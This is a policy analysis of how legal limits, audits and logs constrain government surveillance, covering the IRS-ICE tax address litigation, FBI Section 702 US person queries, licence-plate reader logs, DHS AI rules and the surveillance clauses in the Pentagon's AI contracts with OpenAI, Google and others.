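Tax records have stronger protection than the Privacy Act provides. After the Watergate scandal, Congress used section 6103 of the tax code to bar the Internal Revenue Service from sharing them with other agencies except under precise conditions. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rule can face prosecution.

In April 2025 the IRS agreed to give ICE the addresses of people ICE suspected of being in the country illegally. ICE asked about up to 1.28 million people. Two groups of plaintiffs challenged the arrangement in Washington, and the same appeals court ruled differently on their challenges.

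The first group, immigrants' organisations, challenged the agreement itself and lost. Section 6103 lets the IRS disclose some information for non-tax criminal investigations, but not "taxpayer return information", which is what people report on their returns. The plaintiffs argued that this protected addresses. The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument in *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* in February 2026. As quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement*, the court reasoned that the statute expressly excludes a taxpayer's identity, which includes the address, from "taxpayer return information". The IRS could therefore supply addresses if ICE sent a complete request.

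The second group challenged what the IRS had done in practice, and won. A complete request from ICE had to include the taxpayer's name and address. The IRS accepted any entry with a five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it was not a real postal code. *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the IRS had sent ICE 47,289 records by the time a judge intervened.

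Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly suspended the policy on 21 November 2025. In *CTR v IRS Opinion* (2025), she found that the IRS had broken section 6103 and, separately, that it had not acknowledged or explained its departure from a long practice of strict confidentiality. Koops makes a similar complaint about function creep, that officials present a change of kind as more of the same. Under US administrative law, a court can block a change because the agency failed to acknowledge or explain it.

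In February 2026 a senior IRS official admitted in a sworn statement that the agency had shared data even when ICE's requests lacked enough information to identify someone. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*, Kollar-Kotelly then counted about 42,695 violations, which is roughly nine in every ten records sent.

The appeals court upheld the suspension on 8 September 2026. Judge Cornelia Pillard objected that the IRS had automated the review of millions of records without checking any individual request. When the government complained that the rules hindered law enforcement, Pillard replied that this was "a gripe with Congress, not the court". The opinion also included a warning of "steep civil and criminal consequences" for staff who wilfully broke the law, as FedScoop reported.

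The Congressional Hispanic Caucus, a group of lawmakers that supported the plaintiffs, said the suspension was still in force after that ruling. A court in Massachusetts had meanwhile barred ICE from using the addresses it already had, and an appeal in that case was pending in July. The Massachusetts order matters because stopping the IRS from sending more records doesn't prevent ICE from using the copies it already has.

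The two Washington rulings are consistent because the agreement was lawful on paper and officials broke it from the start. Someone who read only the agreement, as an outsider reads a published AI contract, would have found nothing wrong.

### Who could sue, and how long it took

| Case | Who sued | From complaint to first court order | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German criminal police law | Individuals | About 7 years | Parliament rewrote the law; part of the new version failed in 2024 |
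| Police software in Hesse | Individuals, with civil rights groups | Under 4 years | Stricter conditions, then a new law |
| Social Security records | Unions and a retirees' group | 1 month | 11 weeks without most access |
| Federal personnel records | Unions and employees | 4 months | Access ended; the remedy is undecided |
| Tax addresses | Taxpayer and business groups, unions | 9 months | Sharing stopped after 47,289 records |

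US courts acted much faster, mainly because they can suspend a policy before deciding whether it is lawful. The American cases also began sooner. *IRS Broke Law 42K Times By Giving Info To ICE, Judge Says* (Farrell, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs in the tax case filed on 17 February 2025, before the IRS and ICE had signed their agreement. The court still took nine months to act, which was too slow to stop the transfer.

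German courts are slower, but it is easier to bring a case before them. Someone who challenges a law on secret surveillance need only show that the law makes it reasonably likely that the police have watched them. The complainants against Hesse included a defence lawyer and a retired teacher whom the domestic intelligence service had observed since her youth.

In the United States, plaintiffs need a concrete injury of their own to have standing. The Center for Taxpayer Rights, the lead plaintiff in the tax case, helps people in disputes with the IRS. It argued that fear of the new policy was driving its clients away. The appeals court accepted that the coalition of plaintiffs had standing, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

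That argument worked because the policy was public, and clients can't be frightened away by a policy they have never heard of. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a foreign intelligence programme because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted their calls. If an agency secretly profiled residents with a language model, their lawsuits would probably fail for the same reason. Audits and a special surveillance court, rather than lawsuits by the people affected, have revealed most of the known breaches in the foreign intelligence programme, such as the FBI's improper searches.

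A vendor can sue over its own contract or its own treatment, as Anthropic has done, but not over a resident's privacy. Residents usually can't enforce a contract between a company and the government, so if the government breaks a licence's ban on domestic monitoring, the people it monitors may have no case under that licence.

### Banning AI surveillance by statute

Congress could give residents such a case by turning the ban into law. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, would bar the Department of Defense from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. It would not cover ICE or the FBI, which belong to other departments. The bill lapses unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

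An earlier bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would have restricted data instead of AI by stopping agencies from buying records they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. It passed the House of Representatives in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Such a law would cut off much of the data that makes domestic profiling possible, whichever model an agency used.

The tax case suggests that a ban should set requirements a judge can easily check. Kollar-Kotelly could count violations because section 6103 required an address and ICE's requests often lacked one. A judge applying a ban on "mass surveillance" would first have to decide how many people must be affected for it to count as "mass", and whether analysing purchased data is surveillance at all. Congress could avoid some of these questions by requiring a named suspect and a written reason before an agency uses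 a model to profile anyone in the country. It could also let people sue for a fixed sum without proving financial loss. Someone would still have to tell them that the agency had profiled them, as Germany's court already requires after covert surveillance.

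## What audits and usage logs have found

The best-measured use restriction inside any security agency limits the purposes for which the FBI can search foreign intelligence for information about Americans. Government lawyers have audited these searches since the programme's early years, and a court has read the results. The record shows that such a restriction can fail badly for years and then improve, and that a good compliance rate can leave out searches nobody logged.

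### How foreign intercepts become searchable for Americans

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, lets the US government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Every year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, certify what kinds of intelligence they want. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a panel of federal judges that mostly works in secret, reviews the procedures but does not choose the targets. The National Security Agency (NSA) or the FBI then picks a foreigner's phone number or email address, and a US communications company must hand over the messages. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimated in its annual transparency report that there were 349,823 targets in 2025 (ODNI (2026)).

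The government may not target an American this way, but the agencies still end up holding messages between Americans and the foreigners they target. An FBI agent can then search the stored messages for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. In law, this is a US person query, where "US person" mainly means a citizen or permanent resident. The search lets the agent use material already gathered about a foreigner to learn about an American.

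The FBI receives material only from targets relevant to its own full national security investigations. In 2025 these were about 3 percent of all targets, or roughly 10,600. But the FBI's work is mostly domestic, so it has more reason than the other agencies to search for Americans. An agent running a search must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and design the search to avoid pulling in much else. A licence for an AI model could contain almost the same rule.

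Some judges think the rule is too weak. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* describes how a federal trial court in New York ruled that the Constitution requires a warrant to search this data for information about a US person, even when the government collected it lawfully. Germany's constitutional court reasoned similarly when it treated analysis as an intrusion separate from collection. Congress has not added a warrant requirement.

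### Five years of violations

Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division audit the FBI's searches and must report every violation they find to the surveillance court. They found no significant problems for the first several years, but this is weak evidence of compliance because the FBI did not require its agents to record why they had searched for someone. The court later noted that the lack of recorded reasons had limited what the auditors could check.

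From about 2016, the auditors found more and more improper searches. The Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) reports that many agents misunderstood the rule. Some used the data for routine vetting, searching for anything bad about a person without a particular reason to expect it. A "batch job" tool let agents run many names at once on a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of violations.

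In 2018 the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's search procedures, as applied, violated the statute and the Constitution. The violations continued, and in 2020 and 2021 the auditors reported improper searches for people arrested during the summer 2020 protests, suspects in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

In September 2021 the court also called the FBI's interpretation of its own rule "unreasonably lenient" and found that the FBI and the Justice Department still did not agree on what the rule meant. The FBI had reported making no searches for Americans purely to find evidence of crime over three months, a figure the court said "strains credulity". In this case the client, the FBI, had redefined the restriction, and establishing that required an auditor with access to the searches and a court with authority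 over their meaning.

Other violations came from a default setting, not from anyone's interpretation of the rules. Because the FBI feared missing a threat, its systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the agent opted out, and many agents searched the data without knowing it.

### What the FBI changed

The FBI's first remedy, in 2019, was to require a reason for each US person query, but agents could choose one from a menu. The court doubted that a menu choice amounted to a statement of facts, and in autumn 2021 the FBI replaced the menu with a box in which agents had to explain the search in their own words. Auditors then found that some agents were accessing the results without filling in the box. Since September 2023, the system has required the explanation before the search runs.

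In mid-2021 the FBI also reversed the default, so that an agent now has to choose to include Section 702 data. The inspector general said this change had a "major impact", because it removed most of the accidental searches. That summer the FBI also began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batch jobs, and it later extended the requirement to all batch jobs. Batch jobs had caused tens of thousands of violations between 2019 and 2021. Since that extension, auditors have found only two batch searches that lacked a proper basis.

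Congress wrote many of these changes into law in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024. The act also required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every US person query in advance, except in emergencies, and banned nearly all searches made only to find evidence of a crime. The Justice Department had to audit, within 180 days, every query the FBI labelled as concerning a US person.

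The same act widened the purpose of Section 702 by adding the international trade in illicit drugs to the definition of foreign intelligence. The surveillance court approved collection for that purpose in April 2025, after refusing two months earlier because the NSA's and CIA's procedures did not spell out the stricter standard for information about US persons. Congress made the change openly, but the programme now extends beyond the terrorism that the public associates with it.

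The share of reviewed searches that failed the FBI's basic standard fell from about 9.4 percent in 2021 to 3.1 percent in 2022, and to under 1 percent in the year after the act. In that last year, auditors checked about 9,089 US person queries and found 127 violations of any kind. Of these, 68 failed the basic standard: 37 were typing errors, 13 were searches run without a filter that should have narrowed them, and only 18 lacked enough facts to justify searching for the person at all.

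DOJ OIG acknowledged that these figures have limits. It relied on the auditors' judgements and did not re-examine individual searches. It had one year of data and would not conclude that the problem was over. The percentages are also not perfectly comparable, because the earlier ones came from partial reviews, while the latest covers every search that the FBI labelled as a US person query.

The labels are a weak point, because an agent who marks an American as a foreigner avoids both the approval and the universal audit. Auditors checked for this by reviewing 10,667 searches that 18 field offices and one headquarters division had labelled as concerning foreigners. They found 64 violations in which the search was really for a US person, a small share that the universal audit would have missed.

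### How much of the decline is real

The number of searches fell even faster than the error rate. The table shows how many different US person search terms the FBI used.

| Year to November | Search terms | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 2.96 million | The FBI reversed the default midway through the year |
| 2022 | 119,383 | First full year under the new default |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Explanation required before the search |
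| 2024 | 5,518 | Advance approval required from April |
| 2025 | 7,413 | First full year under the 2024 act |

*Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, reports a 94 percent drop in searches between 2022 and 2025. The larger drop came a year earlier, and only part of it reflects better behaviour. Intelligence officials attributed about 1.9 million of the 2021 searches to an investigation of foreign hackers trying to break into US infrastructure. The new default then removed searches that agents had never meant to make. This left Americans' messages less exposed, but it does not show that agents had become more careful.

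The FBI also stopped counting repeat searches and now counts each term once. This reduced the 2022 total from about 204,000 to 119,383. The change explains little of the overall trend, since the total fell by more than 90 percent from 2021 to 2022 under either method.

Batch jobs also inflate the figures. If one name in a batch of 50 belongs to an American, the FBI counts 50 US person queries. The FBI ran 51 batch jobs in the spring of 2022 and five in the spring of 2025, so earlier totals probably overstate the number of Americans involved by more than recent totals do.

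The decline since 2023 is harder to judge because some searches were missing from the log. In August 2024 Justice Department officials learned of a tool in the FBI's main system that let agents pull up a foreign target's messages and then narrow them to those involving a particular participant, who might be American. The FBI had not treated this filtering as a new search. According to *FISA Section 702* (2026), a brief from the Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, agents who used the tool recorded no reasons and obtained no approvals, and auditors never saw the searches. The Justice Department told the surveillance court that it had switched the tool off in early 2025.

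The Brennan Center reasonably concludes that the true number of searches for 2024 is probably unknowable. Still, the requirement for a lawyer's approval is a more likely cause of most of the decline than uncounted searches. More than 51,000 search terms run through the tool would have had to go uncounted in 2024 to explain the whole fall from 2023, and if agents were already using the tool in 2023, that year's total is too low as well. The compliance rate is less reliable because it covers only the searches that agents logged, and agents who wanted to avoid the approval form had a way to do so.

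The problem apparently returned. On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court renewed the programme for a year but objected to filtering tools that agencies use on the raw data, according to The American Prospect (2026), which cites a New York Times report. The ruling is classified. The Brennan Center, also relying on press reports, says that the FBI had been using a second, similar tool and that the NSA and CIA also had such tools.

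Two weeks after the ruling, and a week before the Times revealed it, the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, published a favourable report. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, summarised the report as finding that compliance was 98.5 percent and that the government now logs use of the filter as several separate searches. The ruling and the report may describe different tools. The public can't tell which tools the agencies now log, because the ruling that would settle the question is secret.

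### Fewer readers, and a law that has lapsed

The watchdog normally has five members and needs three to conduct oversight, but it issued the report under a special policy for when it has fewer, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The watchdog's staff worried that agents were now searching too little and might miss threats, and several officials told the inspector general the same. The concern is reasonable, since 786 of the search terms in 2025 were meant primarily to protect the American in question, such as a possible victim of foreign hackers. But the evidence is anecdotal, and neither report identified a threat that the FBI had missed because agents searched too little.

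Other checks have weakened. The FBI's internal audit office has had more than a dozen vacancies, and in March 2025 its staff learned that the office would lose its status as a separate division. The 2024 act's requirement to audit every US person query was due to end by 20 April 2026. The inspector general recommended that the Justice Department continue these audits anyway.

Congress then let Section 702 expire in June 2026. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that collection continues under the court's existing orders until 17 March 2027. In November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress, while Senator Ron Wyden and privacy groups insisted on major reforms, such as a warrant requirement.

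Lawmakers are deciding this without part of the audit record. Wyden has tried without success to get the March ruling released, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank. Cato has asked the FBI for records of surveillance violations. Three days before the law was due to expire, the FBI was planning to release a first batch of 128 pages in August.

### When nobody types a name

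All of these controls start when an agent types a name, a number or an address. Faiza Patel argues in Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that a language model can make that step unnecessary. If an agent asked who was organising a protest, the model could search by meaning and name an American whose messages never contain the word "protest". The agent would not have entered an identifier, so nothing would mark the request as a US person query.

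Patel sees similar problems with two other safeguards. Agencies replace Americans' names in intelligence reports with labels such as "a US person", and anyone who wants the name must file a request. A model that reads enough reports might identify the person without one. Agencies must generally delete unreviewed messages after five years unless an official certifies that they have intelligence value. A model could draft thousands of these justifications, and the official might sign them without much thought. The danger is greater for material collected abroad under Executive Order 12333 because no court supervises that collection.

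Patel describes how agencies could use models to get around these rules. There is no public evidence that any agency has done so, and any ruling by the surveillance court on the subject remains classified. The argument is still persuasive because the filtering tools, which are much simpler software, had already caused the same problem. They fell outside the agencies' definition of a search, so the log was no longer complete.

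Language models could also make auditing easier, because a typed prompt usually reveals more about an analyst's purpose than a bare phone number does. Under the rule for batch jobs, one American in a batch makes the whole batch a US person query. An agency could close the gap by treating any model session that returns information about an American the same way. The approval would have to come before the analyst sees the answer, since nobody can know beforehand whom the model will name. This would catch the analyst in the invented intelligence agency who asks for a ranking of everyone mentioned in a set of calls.

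The volume of searches would be a problem even with a good definition. Government lawyers reviewed about 175 US person queries a week in the year after the 2024 act. Software agents built on language models could run that many in minutes. In testimony to Congress, Guariglia (2026), an analyst at EFF, argued that many protections against surveillance had relied on how much labour it took to follow a person. Auditors' ability to read every search also depends on searches taking labour to run, though auditors could use models to sort the logs.

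### Licence-plate readers

The FBI's auditors have security clearances and work for the same department as the FBI. Journalists and campaigners, by contrast, have examined the logs of police licence-plate readers. Flock Safety, a US company, supplies roadside cameras that record passing cars, and police departments can let forces elsewhere search their cameras' records. Each search is logged with who ran it and the reason they typed. Many states let the public request these logs.

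In May 2025, 404 Media reported on a log of Flock camera searches from the police in Danville, Illinois. It contained more than 4,000 searches that police around the country had run for federal authorities or for reasons that suggested immigration enforcement, such as "immigration" and "ICE". ICE had no contract with Flock at the time, so its purchasing records could not have revealed these searches. They appeared in Danville's log because a nationwide search leaves a record with every department whose cameras it covers.

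Officers sometimes typed more candid reasons for their searches than officials gave later. That same month, a Texas sheriff's office searched cameras across the country for a woman and recorded that she had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, but EFF later obtained records showing that deputies had opened a death investigation concerning the fetus. EFF also analysed 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies and found that over 50 had run searches connected with protests.

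Illinois already prohibited sharing license plate data for immigration enforcement, and its secretary of state demanded changes. Flock cut off dozens of out-of-state agencies from Illinois cameras and added a filter to block searches whose stated reason mentioned immigration or abortion. In August 2025 it paused its pilot projects with federal agencies after a state audit found that one of them had given Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data. A Virginia law that took effect in July 2025 limited what police could use license plate readers for and how long they could keep the data. California sued the city of El Cajon that October for sharing plate data with police in other states. In early 2026 police in Mountain View, California, turned off their Flock cameras after finding that a nationwide search setting had given outside agencies access without the department's knowledge.

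Flock hosted the system and held the logs throughout, but outsiders found the immigration searches. Like Microsoft in the Unit 8200 case, Flock had evidence on its own servers and acted after the findings were published.

The filter on stated reasons may also make the log less useful, because an officer who knows that the word "immigration" will block a search can type "investigation" instead. The FBI's system guards against this better, because a lawyer reads the explanation before the search and an auditor can compare it with the case file afterwards.

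### When agencies report on themselves

The GAO (2026), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FBI relies on its staff to report their own violations in preliminary inquiries called assessments. The FBI noted that this probably undercounts violations but had not checked whether other tools could find them. Justice Department auditors visit each field office about every four years and review a sample of its national security assessments.

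The Department of Homeland Security's public inventory of AI uses also depends on self-reporting. It can be informative, and has disclosed, for example, that ICE uses language models to summarise tips. But Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, conclude that the department and ICE have not met even the minimal transparency standards set by the Trump administration. Even a complete inventory would describe only tools and their official purposes, and not the individual requests employees make, which is where function creep would appear.

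The Department of Homeland Security updated its internal AI rules in September 2026 but kept a ban on using AI for improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals". According to *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026), the department's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement, including the bans. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Wilkinson that a waiver doesn't need independent review, notice to Congress or the public, or an end date.

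Any waiver by the Homeland Security officer must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, and nobody has reported that the officer has used the power to permit a banned use. But if the officer waived the ban on large-scale monitoring, an auditor checking the department's compliance would find no violation. Exceptions are normal, but this one has no limit comparable to the one in the 2024 surveillance act. That act lets FBI agents skip advance approval only when a life is at risk, and the FBI must report how many batch searches used the exception. No batch searches used it in the year to November 2025.

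This matters for ICE's new contract with Thomson Reuters Special Services to monitor a million people. ICE told Wilkinson it would check any use of AI by the contractor against the directive. The directive also requires the department to share its custom-built models and code across the government. Bowman warned that another office could then use a model reviewed for one mission on a different one, for which the original privacy review might be wrong.

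### What made audits work

The cases suggest four conditions: a complete log, a recorded reason for each use, someone outside the unit doing the searches who reads the log, and consequences for violations. The table includes Graphite, the spyware Paragon sold to Italy.

| Case | Complete log? | Reason recorded? | Outside reader? | Consequence? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI searches before 2019 | No | No | Justice Department and court | Court ruling | Violations found late |
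| FBI searches, 2019–2021 | No; many mislabelled | Mostly menu choices | Justice Department and court | Court criticism | Abuses exposed but not stopped |
| FBI searches since April 2024 | Yes, apart from filtering tools | Yes, in the agent's words | Justice Department, court and inspector general | Possible loss of access | Few errors among logged searches |
| FBI filtering tool | No | No | None until August 2024 | Tool switched off | Past use unknown |
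| Licence-plate readers | Largely | Yes, but unchecked | Press and public | Access cut; lawsuits | Misuse exposed; vendor and states reacted |
| Graphite in Italy | Apparently | Not public | Parliamentary committee, not the vendor | Contract ended | One target still disputed |
| Homeland Security inventory | No; lists tools | General purpose only | No regular outside check known | Bans can be waived | Shows what tools exist |

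The complete log matters most because nothing else on the list can replace it. The FBI had lawyers, a court and an approval form when agents were using the filtering tool, but none of them helped until someone learned that the tool existed. A licence should therefore define what the client must log by the model's outputs as well as its inputs.

Written reasons helped when agents had to record them before searching and someone later compared them with the facts. They also seem to help the people who search. One FBI field office requires written reasons and a lawyer's approval for all its Section 702 searches, and staff there told the inspector general that they valued the "top cover", meaning protection if someone later questioned a search.

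The outside reviewer does not have to be fully independent. The National Security Division is part of the same department as the FBI, yet it reported thousands of violations. It had a duty to report them to a court, which could reject the FBI's reading of the rule. Governments will probably accept such a reviewer more easily than a vendor, as Italy's dispute with Paragon suggests, so it would be better for a licence to name an inspector general or a court.

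Sanctions have the weakest evidence of the four. The FBI introduced escalating penalties in June 2023, starting with suspension and retraining for a first negligent violation. By then the error rate had fallen from 9.4 to 3.1 percent. According to the government's fact sheet, staff involved in a violation lose access immediately, but the inspector general found that suspension was optional and that officials sometimes waived it. Penalties may still deter deliberate abuse, which is rare and hard to measure.

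Changing the software probably did more to reduce misuse than punishing people did. Auditors reported violations for about five years before the FBI reversed the default setting, and searches then fell sharply within months. The audits had identified the problem, but someone with authority over the system had to fix it, and the FBI did so only under pressure from a court that could have ended the programme.

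## What AI contracts with governments say

Most of the US Department of War's contracts with AI companies are secret. OpenAI has published a few clauses of its agreement, journalists have forced the release of redacted copies of other contracts, and the policy the department's negotiators follow is public. None of OpenAI's published clauses gives anyone the role that Justice Department auditors have at the FBI. Apart from OpenAI's own monitoring, the limits on use depend on their wording and on what a vendor can do if it thinks the department has broken them.

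### The "any lawful use" memorandum

Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War, ordered officials in a strategy memorandum he signed on 9 January to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July (Department of War, 2026). Tillipman thinks Hegseth's separate order to use models without usage policy constraints covers software as well as contracts. If so, a vendor that dropped its written ban would still conflict with the policy if its model refused certain requests.

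Other parts of the memorandum make it easier to give models new users and new data. Hegseth wanted three million civilian and military staff to have access to leading models, at every level of classification. The department's chief digital and AI office may order the release of any department data to cleared users with a "valid purpose", which the memorandum does not define. Anyone who denies that office's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal, and intelligence data must receive "parallel treatment".

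Hegseth reasoned that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That view is defensible for a military that expects to face an AI-equipped rival. But the department was removing limits on what its staff could do with the models while giving more staff access to more data.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks at the end of February and published the main clauses. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes". When it handles private information for intelligence, it must comply with authorities including the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". It also may not use it for domestic law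 enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws allow this. That act, from 1878, generally keeps the military out of police work.

These clauses added little to existing law. A ban on "unconstrained" monitoring permits monitoring under constraints, and every US intelligence programme has some. The FBI was subject to a rule, a court and auditors when its agents improperly searched for protesters and members of Congress, so those searches were not "unconstrained". The words "as consistent with these authorities" refer to laws the department already had to obey.

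After several days of criticism, Altman asked the department for stronger language. OpenAI published two more sentences on 2 March. The two sides had not yet formally signed them when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the change. Under the first, "consistent with applicable laws", the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S ...". In the second, the department accepts that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of such people, even with personal data it has bought.

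Suppose the invented intelligence agency used OpenAI's model under these terms. An analyst asks the model to summarize the calls of a suspect in Aleppo and list everyone the suspect talks to. One of them is a US citizen in Detroit, and after fifty calls the model has described that person's family, work and politics in some detail. The agency can say it intended to study only the suspect. US agencies call such material "incidental", meaning the American was not the target, even if the agency knew it would pick up Americans' conversations. Tillipman warns that, without a broader definition of surveillance, the word "intentionally" may "swallow the prohibition".

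The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) describes an earlier use of a similar word, "wittingly". In March 2013 Senator Wyden asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no and, when pressed, added "not wittingly". Snowden's disclosures a few months later showed that the NSA routinely collected such data.

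Still, the contract probably needed a word like this. A model that processes foreign intercepts will come across Americans, and the department would breach an absolute ban the first time that happened. The contract could instead have set a procedure for these cases, such as requiring analysts to record a reason whenever they ask for more about an American who appears in the model's output.

If the analyst then types the Detroit resident's name and asks for everything the model can find, the request is clearly deliberate. The agency could still argue that analysing messages it already holds is not "tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", because the published clauses define none of these words. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act defines electronic surveillance by how someone acquires information, not how they later analyse it. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told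 The Intercept he doubted the department would count compiling dossiers on private citizens from government and commercial databases as surveillance. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but other lawyers have raised similar doubts about the wording.

The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could mean that the ban adds to existing law, or that it covers only what the law already forbids. Tillipman thinks the second reading fits the agreement better, because OpenAI defined its limits through laws that the government interprets, while Anthropic wanted explicit bans that it could enforce itself. However, the mention of purchased data supports the first reading. The government believes it can lawfully buy such data, so there would be little reason to mention it if the ban went no further than the law.

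Under either reading, the clause protects only "U.S. persons and nationals". A foreign student or an asylum seeker living in Detroit is usually neither, so the agency could profile them without breaking the clause.

### The NSA, future laws and termination

OpenAI also announced that the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the company's services without a new agreement. This limit would be the easiest to check, because it depends on who logs in and not on why. But the contract language OpenAI published does not include this promise. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that a real exclusion would be in the contract. Carson did not believe the contract contained one, because it would keep the model out of urgent intelligence work on the war with Iran. Altman said the NSA would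 need a "follow-on modification" to the contract, which sounds like a smaller step than a new agreement.

Even a binding exclusion would be easy to get around, because the NSA could send its reports to a military command that is allowed to use the model. Poulson found in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI had an active $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command when it announced the exclusion. Cyber Command, which carries out military operations on computer networks, is not formally an intelligence agency but works closely with the NSA. Paul Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, used to lead both.

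OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance laws "as they exist today", so the department would still have to meet current standards if Congress or the president relaxed them. A clause like this could have protected people in 1942, when Congress suspended the confidentiality rule for the US census. The published wording only partly supports OpenAI's claim. It cites the directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, but cites the surveillance statutes only by the year they were passed, and lawyers normally take such a citation to include later amendments. Other parts of the contract may settle whether those amendments apply.

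Freezing the law would be most useful for the department's own directives, which it can change without a vote in Congress. One of them is the source of the "defined foreign intelligence purpose" requirement. Hegseth's memorandum also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute when they slow down the use of AI. But even if the text is frozen, its interpretation can change. Tillipman points out that the two sides' agreement about what the Fourth Amendment requires will last only until the government changes its mind. A freeze also preserves the gaps in today's law.

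OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, though it does not expect to have to. Tillipman objects that termination comes after the misuse has happened and withdraws the technology entirely. A vendor will hesitate to take such a drastic step over one analyst's prompts. Microsoft used a more practical sanction when it disabled only some services to Unit 8200, and an AI contract could provide for something similar.

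The vendor's other rights depend on the type of contract, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Press reports suggest that these deals are "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the government's main procurement rules. The law that normally governs disputes with federal contractors does not apply to these agreements, so a vendor has only the remedies it negotiated. If the model reaches the military through another company's platform, as Claude did through Palantir's, the restrictions may be in a contract that the government never signed.

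### What The Intercept obtained, and the other vendors

The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts under the Freedom of Information Act. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, including July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". That wording excludes almost nothing a military would want to do.

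Under the contracts, the companies were to forecast the dangers of their coming models for the department, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist, objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own products. A forecast also doesn't give a company the right to stop a use it considers dangerous.

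The department seems to have wanted OpenAI to provide a model with "minimal refusal rates". Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause requesting one in a contract update numbered P00003. A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted an update with that number. OpenAI says that the released version of the update was an early draft, that the company rejected the wording, and that the final contract does not contain it.

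The Pentagon also denies that the parties agreed to the clause, but its account has changed. A government lawyer first confirmed that the version containing the clause was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. OpenAI's denial is specific and may well be right, but the department evidently wanted the clause, and its own lawyer could not immediately say which text was in force.

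Less is known about Google's terms. *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* (Urwin, 2026) summarises reports that Google agreed in April 2026 to let the department use its Gemini models on classified work for "any lawful government purpose", under terms that include usage limits but give Google little control. Google said it remained committed to a consensus that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (Axios, 2026) quotes Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who wrote that the company "can't veto usage" and was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". If Turner is right, Google's terms are weaker than OpenAI's, which at least contain the words "shall not".

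xAI has a classified deal too, but no limits on surveillance in it have become public. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with seven companies, among them SpaceX, which owns xAI. All seven accepted "any lawful use", according to the news site NCT, which cited The Guardian. The department said that having several suppliers would prevent "AI vendor lock", as PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute* reported. It also makes any one vendor's threat to terminate less costly for the department.

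### The clause for civilian agencies

Hegseth's policy does not cover civilian agencies such as ICE, whose work involves monitoring people inside the country. These agencies can buy AI through the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency. In March 2026 GSA proposed a standard clause for AI contracts.

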